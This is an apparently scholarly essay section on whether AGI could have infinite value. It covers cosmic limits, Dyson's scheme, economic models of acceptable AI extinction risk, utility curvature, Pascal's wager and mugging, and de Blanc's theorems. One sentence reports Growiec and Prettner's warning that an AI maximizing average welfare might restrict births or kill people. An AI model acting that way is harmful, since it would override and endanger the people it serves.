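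Whether a horizon exists depends on *dark energy*, whatever is making the expansion speed up. Physicists describe it by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, w. If w is constant and above −1, the size of the universe eventually grows in proportion to t raised to the power 2/(3(1 + w)). The integral converges when this power is greater than 1, which happens when w is below −1/3. A *cosmological constant*, which represents a fixed energy of empty space in Einstein's equations, has w = −1. Expansion is then exponential, and the integral also converges. Sandberg and Manheim cite a measured value of −0.98 ± 0.06, well below −1/3.

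Time may also be limited. Many theories predict that protons will eventually decay, which would destroy all ordinary matter, and that black holes will slowly evaporate. This would leave a thin scatter of particles too far apart to affect one another, a state often called *heat death*. That state is extremely far in the future. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman (2000) estimate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the available energy could in principle support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

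After heat death, random fluctuations might very occasionally assemble a conscious brain, and given endless time there could be infinitely many. Sandberg and Manheim reply that nothing anyone does now could change how many there are or what they experience. These brains would therefore add nothing to the benefit of building AGI, which includes only the difference AGI makes.

### Endless thought on a finite supply of energy

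A finite supply of energy might still allow an infinite amount of thought. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think forever by thinking ever more slowly. He assumed that the speed of a mind is proportional to its temperature T, and that the power it uses is proportional to T². If the mind halves its temperature, it thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy.

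The difficulty is waste heat. The rate at which the mind can radiate heat is at most proportional to T³, which falls faster than T². Below a certain temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind is awake for a fraction of the time that is itself proportional to T, and it continues to radiate heat while asleep. Suppose that T falls in proportion to 1/√t. Then

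total thought is proportional to ∫ dt/t, which has no upper limit, and

total energy is proportional to ∫ dt/t^1.5, which is finite.

Each time the universe becomes ten times older, the mind does the same amount of additional thinking, using only about a third as much energy as in the previous tenfold period. The total energy it uses is therefore finite, while the total amount of thinking is infinite. Ord's singularity theorem also combines a convergent sum with a divergent one, but here the infinite total takes infinite time to reach.

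Krauss and Starkman argue that the scheme fails. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the event horizon produces faint radiation whose temperature never falls. By their formula, this temperature is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A mind would have to spend energy on refrigeration to cool below this, so the energy needed per thought stops falling and a finite supply eventually runs out. The supply would still allow a very large amount of computation, because at that temperature Landauer's limit is about 5 × 10⁵² bits erased per joule.

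Krauss and Starkman also raise objections that apply without a cosmological constant. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. The mind would also gradually lose contact with the background radiation, because it can expect to receive only a finite number of photons in all future time. Because its memory is finite, it must keep erasing old information to think anything new. They conclude that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations, except perhaps by reshuffling the same data forever. In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, they use the accelerating expansion to derive a limit on all future information processing and a date by which Moore's law must end.

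Katherine Freese and William Kinney argue in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that a cosmological constant rules out Dyson's scheme, but some other forms of acceleration may not. If w is constant and even slightly above −1, the temperature of the horizon's radiation falls in proportion to 1/t. That is faster than the 1/√t that Dyson's scheme requires, so the mind can continue to cool. They also suggest, more speculatively by their own account, that the growing horizon keeps making lower energy levels available, which would answer the objection that a finite system must run out of states. Sandberg and Manheim therefore go too far when they say that accelerating expansion rules out Dyson's scheme.

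Even in Freese and Kinney's universe, matter beyond the horizon is out of reach and memory is finite. A memory of N bits has only 2ᴺ possible states, so an endless computation must eventually return to an earlier state and can include only finitely many different thoughts. Whether endless repetition would have infinite value is a question about value rather than physics.

Dyson had a different reply to Krauss and Starkman. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he accepted that his original scheme fails if the acceleration continues, but argued that its core survives if analogue computers replace digital ones. Analogue computers store information in quantities that vary continuously, but Lloyd notes that they face similar limits to digital ones. Sandberg and Manheim add that even if nature were perfectly continuous, with unlimited values between any two, noise would limit the usable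 information to a finite amount.

### New evidence on dark energy

Much of this depends on whether dark energy is constant. In 2021 Sandberg and Manheim wrote that there was no evidence either way. Evidence has since come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which maps galaxies and quasars to trace how the universe has expanded. Its first data release covered observations from May 2021 to June 2022. *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) describes the larger second release as a critical test, because a real change in dark energy should show up more clearly with more data.

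*Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that when DESI's researchers combined their second data release with measurements of radiation from the early universe, the data favoured changing dark energy over a cosmological constant at 3.1 standard deviations. Adding observations of exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the catalogue used. Physicists usually want 5 before they claim a discovery, and the large difference between catalogues is a reason for caution.

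These results don't yet change the estimate of the reachable universe, because the event horizon depends on what dark energy does in the future. The DESI analysis uses the formula

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where w₀ is today's value and w_a measures how it has changed. The data favour a negative w_a. Since *a* increases as the universe grows, the formula then makes w rise without limit, and once w passes −1/3 for good there is no event horizon. But the formula is a straight line that physicists fitted to the past. It is no better a guide to the distant future than an exponential fitted to a few years of AI progress. The DESI results are a good reason to be less sure that the horizon is permanent, but they are little evidence that it will disappear.

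Even without a horizon, resources would not necessarily be infinite. Settlers would still have reached only a finite region by any given date, and proton decay could end their expansion. Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy in any universe that expands forever, because matter becomes more thinly spread and a collecting machine's gravity can draw it in only from a limited distance. If ever larger structures kept forming, they would eventually collapse into black holes along with anyone living in them. This argument relies on rough estimates of how fast energy could be gathered, so it is less secure than the limit a horizon would impose.

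### Leaving the universe, and the chance that physics is wrong

The remaining ways around these limits need physics that nobody has demonstrated. Krauss and Starkman mention *baby universes*, new regions of space that a civilisation might create through black holes or wormholes. Freese and Kinney suggest people might make a universe in a laboratory and move into it, or use wormholes to fetch energy from far away. Neither paper shows how anyone could do this, and Krauss and Starkman call the idea "vastly more speculative" than the rest of their analysis.

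Faster-than-light travel would let settlers pass the event horizon, but under relativity it would also let them send messages into the past. Sandberg and Manheim think that this would cause worse problems for any theory of value than a finite limit does, because it would no longer be clear when a benefit occurs or which action caused it. These problems are a reason to hope that faster-than-light travel is impossible, but the evidence that it is impossible comes from the success of relativity.

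Sandberg and Manheim accept that they can't refute the general objection that current physics may be wrong, but they give two reasons to doubt that a correction would allow infinite value. New theories usually add to old ones, as Einstein's theory of gravity added to Newton's, instead of overturning them. Physicists have also tended to discover tighter limits over time, such as the speed of light.

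The history of computing includes a counterexample to the second reason. In the 1950s John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. Lloyd recounts that this turned out to be false and that Landauer's weaker limit on erasing information replaced it. But endless growth in distinct thoughts or useful goods would require several independent parts of physics to be wrong together, including the predictions about the expansion of the universe, the decay of matter and the storage of information. Sandberg and Manheim consider this very unlikely but give it a probability above zero. How such a probability affects an expected value is a separate, mathematical question.

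## How much benefit more capability and wealth bring

Physical limits leave room for an enormous rise in computing power, but that rise benefits people only if it produces more of the things they want and having more of those things makes their lives better. Step 3 of the argument, that benefit rises without limit as capability grows, depends on both conditions.

### From capability to output

Digital technology has grown faster than the economy for decades. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, cites estimates that the world's capacity to store, send and process data doubles every two to three years, while world output doubles every 20 to 30. At the midpoints of those ranges, output doubles in 25 years while digital capacity grows about 1,000-fold. Growiec argues that output grew more slowly because computers could do only some of the work and people had to do the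 rest.

Some goods may also stay scarce however capable AI becomes. Suppose a household spends 60% of its budget on goods that AI makes free, and the rest on goods whose prices stay the same, such as land in a crowded city or care that people want from another person. If the household wants everything in the old proportions, it can spend its whole budget on the scarce goods and have 2.5 times as much of everything. Further progress in making the free goods adds nothing. As with labour and computing power in research, the gain can grow without limit only if the free goods are good enough substitutes for the scarce ones.

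Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply the idea to a whole economy. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) In their model, output needs both physical action and the information that directs it, and neither can replace the other. As long as some of the thinking requires people, the supply of skilled people limits output, and Growiec and Prettner assume output grows 1.75% a year, in line with history. If AI can do all the thinking, output can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots, which they put at 20–30% a year.

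In Growiec and Prettner's model, the thinking includes the decisions of managers, politicians and generals, so the fastest growth requires people to hand those decisions to AI, which also creates the risk of extinction. Even in the fast case, growth is only exponential, and Growiec and Prettner consider it physically impossible for output to become infinite in finite time. They also assume that energy never runs short, so their fast case is optimistic.

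### From output to welfare

An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire. Economists usually represent this with a *utility function*, which gives a number for how good a year of life is at each level of consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The *curvature* γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ, which is 2 when γ = 1 and 4 when γ = 2. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of zero.

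When γ = 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. As consumption rises, 1/c shrinks towards zero and utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Utility has an upper limit like this for every γ above 1, so even infinite consumption brings only finite utility. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no upper limit, because each doubling of consumption adds another 0.69.

The value of ū depends on how much people value their lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses a typical US figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live for 40 more years. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, utility today is therefore 6, and ū is 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3.

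Now consider a single choice. AI will either raise everyone's consumption to c or, with probability p, kill everyone. Refusing it means staying at today's level. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × u(c) is more than 6, so the highest acceptable risk is

p = 1 − 6/u(c)

With γ = 2, infinite consumption has a utility of 7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7, or 1 in 7. With logarithmic utility, a thousandfold rise in consumption has a utility of 6 + log 1,000, or 12.9, so the highest acceptable risk is 53.5%.

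| Consumption if AI goes well | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times today's | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 times today's | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With γ = 2, doubling consumption brings half the gain that infinite wealth would bring, and a tenfold rise brings nine-tenths. A thousandfold rise brings 99.9%, so infinite wealth would add very little more.

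With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk of extinction approaches 100% as consumption rises, but extremely slowly. AI would have to multiply consumption by about 10²⁵⁸ to justify a 99% risk. If the present population shared 4 × 10⁴⁰ times today's output, one of Sandberg and Manheim's generous figures for the galaxy, each person's utility would be about 99, less than 17 times today's. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but with finite resources the benefit per person is still finite and fairly modest.

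### Weighing growth against extinction

Jones uses the same utility function to ask how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. An imaginary planner who wants the highest expected welfare for everyone makes the choice.

In the simpler of his two models, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a small risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which is 6 today. The planner should continue for another year as long as

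yearly risk × v < yearly growth

The size of the population and the length of the future don't affect this choice, because they multiply both sides equally. If the risk is 1% a year, the planner should run the AI until v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, v = 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57%, so the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, these figures fall to 2.4 years and 2%.

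If the risk is 2% a year instead, the planner should run the AI only until v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner should never start it, whatever γ is. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so his results can't be used to decide how long to run an AI, but they show that doubling an uncertain risk estimate may change the answer completely.

The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about whether AI is worth its risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would gain in expectation from an AI with a 2% yearly risk, while the average American would lose.

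Jones's second model includes a one-off risk when people adopt AI, and it describes life without AI better than the first model does. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question, assuming growth of 30% a year and welfare discounted at 3% a year.

| Curvature γ | Highest acceptable risk in Jones, 10% growth | Jones, infinite consumption | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
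|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones) | 35% | 93% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | – |

In Jones's model with γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, to 7.1%, or 1 in 14. That is half of the 1 in 7 in the single-choice example, where the alternative to AI was to stay at today's consumption forever. In this model, ordinary growth would eventually bring half of the gain (after discounting), so AI adds only the other half.

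With exactly logarithmic utility (γ = 1), infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

Estimates of γ are weak evidence for a ceiling because they come from people's choices at ordinary levels of consumption, while the ceiling depends on the value of γ at levels nobody has experienced. Suppose that γ is 2 up to 100 times today's average consumption and 1 above that. Utility then has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would again justify any risk below 100%. But at present levels of wealth, people would make the same choices as if γ were 2 throughout. Utility would also rise so slowly that even 4 × 10⁴⁰ times today's consumption would raise it only to 7.9. The evidence on γ therefore supports the claim that very large increases in wealth bring modest gains in welfare, but it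 can't show whether welfare has an upper limit.

### Why the estimates for γ = 2 differ so much

For γ = 2, the highest risk that Growiec and Prettner accept is about one in 100,000, thousands of times lower than Jones's. The curvature of utility is the same in both models, so it can't explain the gap. The difference between 30% growth and infinite consumption can't explain it either, because Jones accepts a 4.9% risk for growth of only 10%.

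Most of the gap comes from the value of life. Jones sets ū to match what people's lives are worth to them in consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. Their results for logarithmic utility imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption instead of 6. If consumption is $40,000 a year, that is nearly $2 billion.

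Replacing 6 with 47,000 in the single-choice example lowers the acceptable risk from 1 in 7 to about 1 in 47,000, even for infinite consumption. A more plausible starting point might be 50 times subsistence, since Jones puts US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. The acceptable risk would then be 1 in 50. The near-zero tolerance for risk therefore results mostly from how Growiec and Prettner scale consumption. A later revision of the paper uses γ = 1.5 as its baseline, which gives 0.28%, but a year of life is still worth about 430 years of consumption.

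With logarithmic utility, the choice of scale matters much less, because a year of life is worth 11 years of consumption in their model and 6 in Jones's. But logarithmic utility gives other strange results. A planner with this utility would accept the certain extinction of humanity after 42 years in return for 30% growth until then. The planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Both choices follow from the value of growth without a ceiling, since a short period of extreme growth can outweigh centuries of ordinary life, and missing a future of extreme growth is a huge loss.

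### Longer lives, more beings and better experiences

A limit on how good one year of one person's life can be does not by itself limit the total benefit, because AI could also lengthen lives, make more of them possible, or make new kinds of experience possible. Adding all of this up may give a far larger benefit.

Jones finds that the acceptable risk of extinction is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ = 3. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

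The effect is larger if the future counts for more. In Jones's model, a constant flow of welfare is worth its yearly amount divided by a discount rate, which combines impatience, births and deaths. In one example, the rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, because fewer people die. The future becomes about 11 times as valuable, which is enough to justify a risk of 1 − 1/11, or 91%, even if extra consumption adds almost no value. As the rate with AI approaches zero, the value of adopting AI tends to infinity.

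So the benefit can become infinite again even though each person's yearly welfare has a ceiling, because the model adds up welfare over endless time in a population that grows as the birth rate stays the same and fewer people die. Jones also gives an example in which the population doesn't keep growing. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50% for this.

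These results depend on how welfare adds up across people. Growiec and Prettner weight welfare by N^ν, where N is the population size. If ν = 1, twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. This is the *total view*, on which creating a new happy being is as good as giving the same welfare to existing beings. If ν = 0, only average welfare matters, so adding people with average welfare brings no benefit. If ν = 0.5, a hundred times as many equally happy people are ten times as good. The ceiling disappears for any ν above zero, though the benefit grows more slowly when ν is small.

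Both ends of this range have unwelcome results. On the total view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. For example, a trillion lives with a utility of 0.1 each are better than eight billion with a utility of 7, because they add up to 100 billion instead of 56 billion. On the average view, removing people whose welfare is below average makes the world better. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI aiming to maximize average welfare might restrict births or even kill people.

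Someone who takes the total view must also count future people on both sides of the comparison. If humanity would eventually settle the galaxy without AGI, the settlers' lives are part of what extinction would destroy, and the benefit of AGI to them is only the extra welfare it brings. The same effect appears in Jones's model. When he lowers the discounting but leaves the death rate alone, the risk that infinite consumption justifies falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and it tends to zero as the discounting disappears. Caring more about the distant future can therefore make a risky AGI look much better if it adds years and lives, or much worse if it adds only wealth.

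New kinds of experience would raise the ceiling, ū. The figure of 7 comes from the value present-day Americans put on their lives, and a different kind of mind might be capable of much higher welfare. If AI could raise ū from 7 to 70, the highest acceptable risk in the single-choice example would be 91%. Nobody has evidence of how far ū could rise, and it isn't clear how to compare such a mind's welfare with a human's.

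Even if the value of lives and experiences adds up without a ceiling, physics limits the total. Sandberg and Manheim argue that every being whose welfare matters is a physical object with some mass, so only finitely many can exist in a finite region. If each of the 4 × 10⁴⁰ people in their galaxy example had a utility of 7 a year, the total would be about 3 × 10⁴¹ a year, roughly 5 × 10³⁰ times the most that eight billion people could have. The benefit is very large but finite, provided that no single being's welfare is infinite and that welfare doesn't continue forever.

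### Preferences for something "infinitely better"

Some people would reject that proviso. They might think that a human life is infinitely more valuable than a banana, or that a world without suffering is infinitely better than any world with some. Philosophers call such preferences *lexical* because they work like alphabetical order, in which every word that starts with A comes before every word that starts with B, whatever letters follow.

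Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers can represent even these preferences if the world is finite. Suppose that there are three goods, that any amount of A beats every possible amount of B, and that any amount of B beats every possible amount of C. Let M be the largest number of any one good that could exist. They propose the score

U = N_C + (M + 1)N_B + (M² + 1)N_A

where N_A, N_B and N_C are the amounts of each good. The printed formula contains a mistake. If M is 2, two Bs score 6 and one A scores only 5, which puts them in the wrong order. Replacing M² + 1 with (M + 1)² corrects this. One A then scores 9, while two Bs and two Cs together score 8. The corrected score works like an ordinary three-digit number, in which the first digit always decides the order unless it is tied.

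The method works for any finite number of goods. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the Milky Way's mass could make at most 2 × 10⁴³ bananas or 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries. If a human life outranks any number of bananas, and a banana outranks any number of blueberries, then valuing a human life at about 6 × 10⁸⁸ blueberries is enough to preserve that ranking.

This is enough for choices between certain outcomes, but step 4 of the argument concerns gambles. Suppose M is 2 again and someone can have either one B for certain or a 1% chance of one A. The certain B scores 3 and the gamble scores 0.01 × 9, or 0.09, so B scores higher. But a person who thinks A is infinitely better would take the gamble. Many sets of numbers rank certain outcomes in the same order but rank gambles differently, so the order alone can't show how much risk an outcome is worth.

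For any particular probability of A, a large enough score makes that chance of A better than every possible amount of B and C. A must score more than 800 if the probability is 1%, and more than 8 million if it is one in a million. No finite score works for every probability, because there is always a smaller probability.

Sandberg and Manheim recognise this problem, and reply that some probabilities are too small to be meaningful in a decision. They imagine a man called Robert, who turns down a certain $1 for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. A bank statement showing that he had won could be an error or a forgery. Even if everyone he knew and the newspapers confirmed the win, the evidence might favour it by only 10⁵⁰ to 1. Since he started with odds of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, he should still put the odds that he has won at only 10⁻⁵⁰. Robert can work this out in advance, and Sandberg and Manheim think it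 absurd for him to choose a prize he could never believe he had received.

They then look for the strongest evidence anyone could have. As a generous limit, they take odds equal to the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, about 10 to the power 4.3 × 10¹²². They argue that a probability too low for any evidence to overcome should play no part in a decision. If there is a lowest meaningful probability, A needs only a finite score.

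The argument makes value depend on what someone could confirm. Robert may want the money itself, or want to save lives with it, and either would be good even if he never believed it had happened. A limit on evidence also doesn't limit how unlikely an event can be. Sandberg and Manheim's second argument is that nobody can use a probability that no mind or computer can represent, but a few symbols can express 10 to the power −10²⁰⁰, which is far below their limit, even though no finite memory could represent every number of that size.

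Their reply would make little difference to practical decisions even if it succeeded. For A to outrank B at every meaningful probability, A's score would have to be more than 10 to the power 4.3 × 10¹²² times B's. A 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of one A would then still outweigh all the B in the galaxy, just as it would if A's value were infinite.

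## When an expected value is infinite or undefined

Step 4 of the argument holds only if some possible outcome of AGI has infinite value, or if very large finite outcomes are likely enough to make the expected value infinite. The best-known example with an infinite outcome is the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God.

### Pascal's wager

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson set out Pascal's wager as a choice between two options. Someone who wagers for God gains infinite happiness if God exists, and every other outcome has finite value.

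| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite | finite | infinite |
| Don't wager for God | finite | finite | finite |

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, so wagering for God has the higher expected value even if p is one in a trillion. Replacing "wager for God" with "fund AGI" in the table gives step 4.

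However, the standard theory of expected utility doesn't allow infinite values. One of its usual axioms, *continuity*, requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose that someone prefers salvation to $1, and $1 to nothing. If salvation has infinite value, a gamble between salvation and nothing is better than $1 at every positive probability of salvation and worse at zero, so no gamble is exactly as good as $1. A defender of step 4 therefore needs some reason other than the usual axioms to multiply probabilities by infinity.

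### Why a coin flip would do as well

The philosopher Alan Hájek has a different objection, which grants Pascal all his premises. Suppose a government tosses a coin and funds AGI only if it lands heads. If funding AGI has infinite expected value and not funding it has a finite value f, the coin toss is worth

½ × ∞ + ½ × f = ∞.

The same is true if the government holds a lottery with a million tickets and funds AGI only if ticket number 1 wins. These options are called *mixed strategies*, and by the argument's standard they are exactly as good as funding AGI outright.

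Hájek argues that almost any action may count as a mixed strategy. Someone still deciding whether to wager for God has some chance of doing so, and therefore has no reason to stop deliberating. Similarly, a government that spends its whole budget on roads leaves some chance that it will fund AGI later, so if AGI has infinite expected value, the roads do too. The argument that infinite expected value makes AGI worth any finite cost therefore gives no reason to choose AGI over roads.

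A 90% chance of infinite happiness is surely better than a 10% chance, even though ordinary arithmetic with infinity gives both the same expected value. Hájek and Jackson describe two ways to respect this judgement. One is to add a rule that people should choose the highest probability of the infinite outcome. The other is to use a different kind of infinite number, which becomes smaller when multiplied by a fraction and larger when something is added to it. The second property conflicts with Pascal's view that nothing can be added to infinity. Supporters of AGI can accept the second approach more easily than he could because they don't share his theology.

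But the repaired argument no longer leads to step 5. A funder would have to ask which use of the money most raises the chance of infinite benefit. It might be building AGI, but it might also be preventing a nuclear war or building AGI more slowly and safely. Spending almost any amount on AGI could then be a mistake, because the same money would raise that chance more elsewhere.

### Finite outcomes with an infinite mean

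In the St Petersburg game, which dates from 1713, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the casino pays $2ⁿ. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds exactly $1 to the expected value, which is

1 + 1 + 1 + … dollars,

and has no limit. Every prize is finite, and half of all players win only $2. As Hájek and Jackson note, most people would not pay more than $20 to play.

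Suppose the casino has only 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and pays out everything it has whenever it owes more. The first 40 prizes still add $1 each, and all longer runs of tosses together add another $1, so the expected value falls from infinity to $41.

To see when a mean is infinite, let V be the value of the future, and suppose for now that it is never below 1. Its expected value equals the area under the curve that gives the chance of exceeding each level v. Suppose this chance is v^(−α), where α measures how quickly large values become rare. Then

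expected value = 1 + ∫ v^(−α) dv, taken from 1 to infinity.

If α is above 1, the integral is 1/(α − 1), so the expected value is finite. If α is 1 or less, it is infinite. The St Petersburg game is on the boundary, at α = 1, because the chance of winning at least v dollars is roughly proportional to 1/v. In the lottery that pays *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, the chance of winning at least v falls faster than any power of 1/v, which is why its expected value was only 2.

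Now suppose that α = ½ and that physics limits the value of the future to B, so that anything above B counts as B. The integral stops at B, and

expected value = 1 + 2(√B − 1) = 2√B − 1.

With a cap of 10¹², the expected value is about 2 million. With a cap of 10⁴⁰, it is 2 × 10²⁰.

| α | Cap of 10¹² | Cap of 10⁴⁰ | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 29 | 93 | infinite |
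| 0.9 | 149 | 100,000 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 2 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | infinite |

When α = ½, the chance that V exceeds 10¹² is one in a million, so raising the cap from 10¹² to 10⁴⁰ changes only those rare outcomes. The median stays at 4, but the expected value grows by a factor of 10¹⁴. With the higher cap, half of the expected value comes from outcomes that reach the cap, which have a total probability of 10⁻²⁰.

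A finite expected value can therefore be as hard to use as an infinite one. A natural cap would be 4 × 10⁴⁰, Sandberg and Manheim's generous estimate of how many people the galaxy's mass could make. Using it would give a finite answer, but one that depends mostly on the galaxy's mass and the assumed α, and hardly at all on what AGI is likely to do.

Evidence about α is also very hard to get. Without a cap, the expected value is 11 when α = 1.1 and infinite when α = 0.9, but the chance of exceeding 1,000 is small in both cases, at about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 respectively. A statistician could tell the two apart after many thousands of draws, but humanity will observe only one.

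### The chance that physics is wrong

Physical limits give a finite cap only if they are correct. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that they are wrong and that infinite value is possible. With α = ½ and a cap of 10⁴⁰ in the other cases, the expected value is

(1 − 10⁻⁹) × 2 × 10²⁰ + 10⁻⁹ × ∞ = ∞.

Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that "any probability that this argument is wrong would lead to an expected infinite value". Their case for finite value therefore can't make the *expected* value finite by itself. They have several replies to this problem.

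Their observation that physicists have tended to discover more limits over time may lower the probability of infinite value, but it can't lower it to zero. They also propose ignoring probabilities too small for any possible evidence to overcome, but this doesn't help either, because their threshold is so low that hardly anyone could be that sure current physics is right.

They also point out that such infinities exist only if the laws of physics differ from what we think. An expected value already accounts for this by multiplying the infinite value by its probability, and the product is still infinite.

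Their best reply concerns attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200. If the same choice came up 100 times, the gamble would be much more attractive, because taking it every time would bring $12,000 on average, with only about a 2% chance of bringing less than the certain $10,000. Repetition is therefore one reason to maximise expected value, but it does not apply to uncertainty about the laws of physics, because there is only one answer and no series of independent bets over which luck could average out.

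This weakens step 4 by removing one argument for maximising expected value, but other arguments don't depend on repetition, such as John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the preferences of many people. Sandberg and Manheim would still need a rule to replace expected value, and they don't settle on one. They mention a *moral parliament*, which treats a person's competing ethical theories like political parties that bargain, so that no theory can dominate just because it implies infinite stakes. That would help someone who is unsure about ethics, but not someone who is sure that only total welfare matters and is unsure about physics.

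### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's Mugging*, shows that a similar problem can arise without any infinite outcome. In his dialogue, whose name comes from a 2007 post by Yudkowsky, a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet. In return the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal values each happy day equally, without limit, and thinks the money in his wallet is worth one such day. He gives the mugger's promise a probability of only one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). But

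10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days,

so he hands over the wallet.

The mugger succeeds because he can choose the size of the reward after hearing how sceptical Pascal is. Pascal could protect himself if larger promises made him sufficiently more sceptical. For example, if he gave a promise of N days a probability of 1/N², its expected value would be only 1/N days, and a bigger promise would be worth less. If his probability falls more slowly than 1/N, some promise will be big enough to get his wallet. Bouchard's parody of funding for friendly AI works the same way.

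One response, which Hájek and Jackson report, is that for every mugger who would reward Pascal for paying, there might be another who would reward him for refusing. If the two are equally likely, their offers cancel out. But the probabilities have to match almost exactly, because if the second mugger is even 2% less likely than the first, paying still gains Pascal two expected days, twice what his wallet is worth.

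Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) gives a less fanciful version of the case. A stranger in a pub asks one of Pascal's descendants for a pint, citing the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. This chance depends on plausible facts instead of magic, so it is harder to dismiss. The stranger's argument is also closer to the real arguments about AGI, in which a small change in the probability of a good future may outweigh a large and certain benefit today.

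### De Blanc's theorem

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that the problem can arise without a mugger. The paper considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable environment consistent with its observations so far. These probabilities can be very small, but they must stay above some positive lower limit that a program can calculate for each environment. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities are finite and well defined only if the function is bounded.

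The proof works because short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose the *n*th program has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, and let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs produces before stopping. B(*n*) grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function, including 2ⁿ, infinitely often. For each of these huge numbers, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers at least that much utility. The environment's probability is small, but the utility is so large that their product is at least 1. Infinitely many terms of the sum are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum can't converge to a finite value.

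Even an enormous utility can have a short description. For example, an instruction to produce 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ units of utility might take about 200 bits to write. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would give it a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, which hardly reduces the expected utility.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and learns as it goes. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If its utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies.

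The theorem has demanding assumptions, and de Blanc himself questions one of them. His agent cares only about its own perceptions, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family itself. He suggests that the theorem might not apply if the utility function depended on something else or could not be computed, or if the agent considered fewer environments. The simplest way to avoid the result is to use a bounded utility function.

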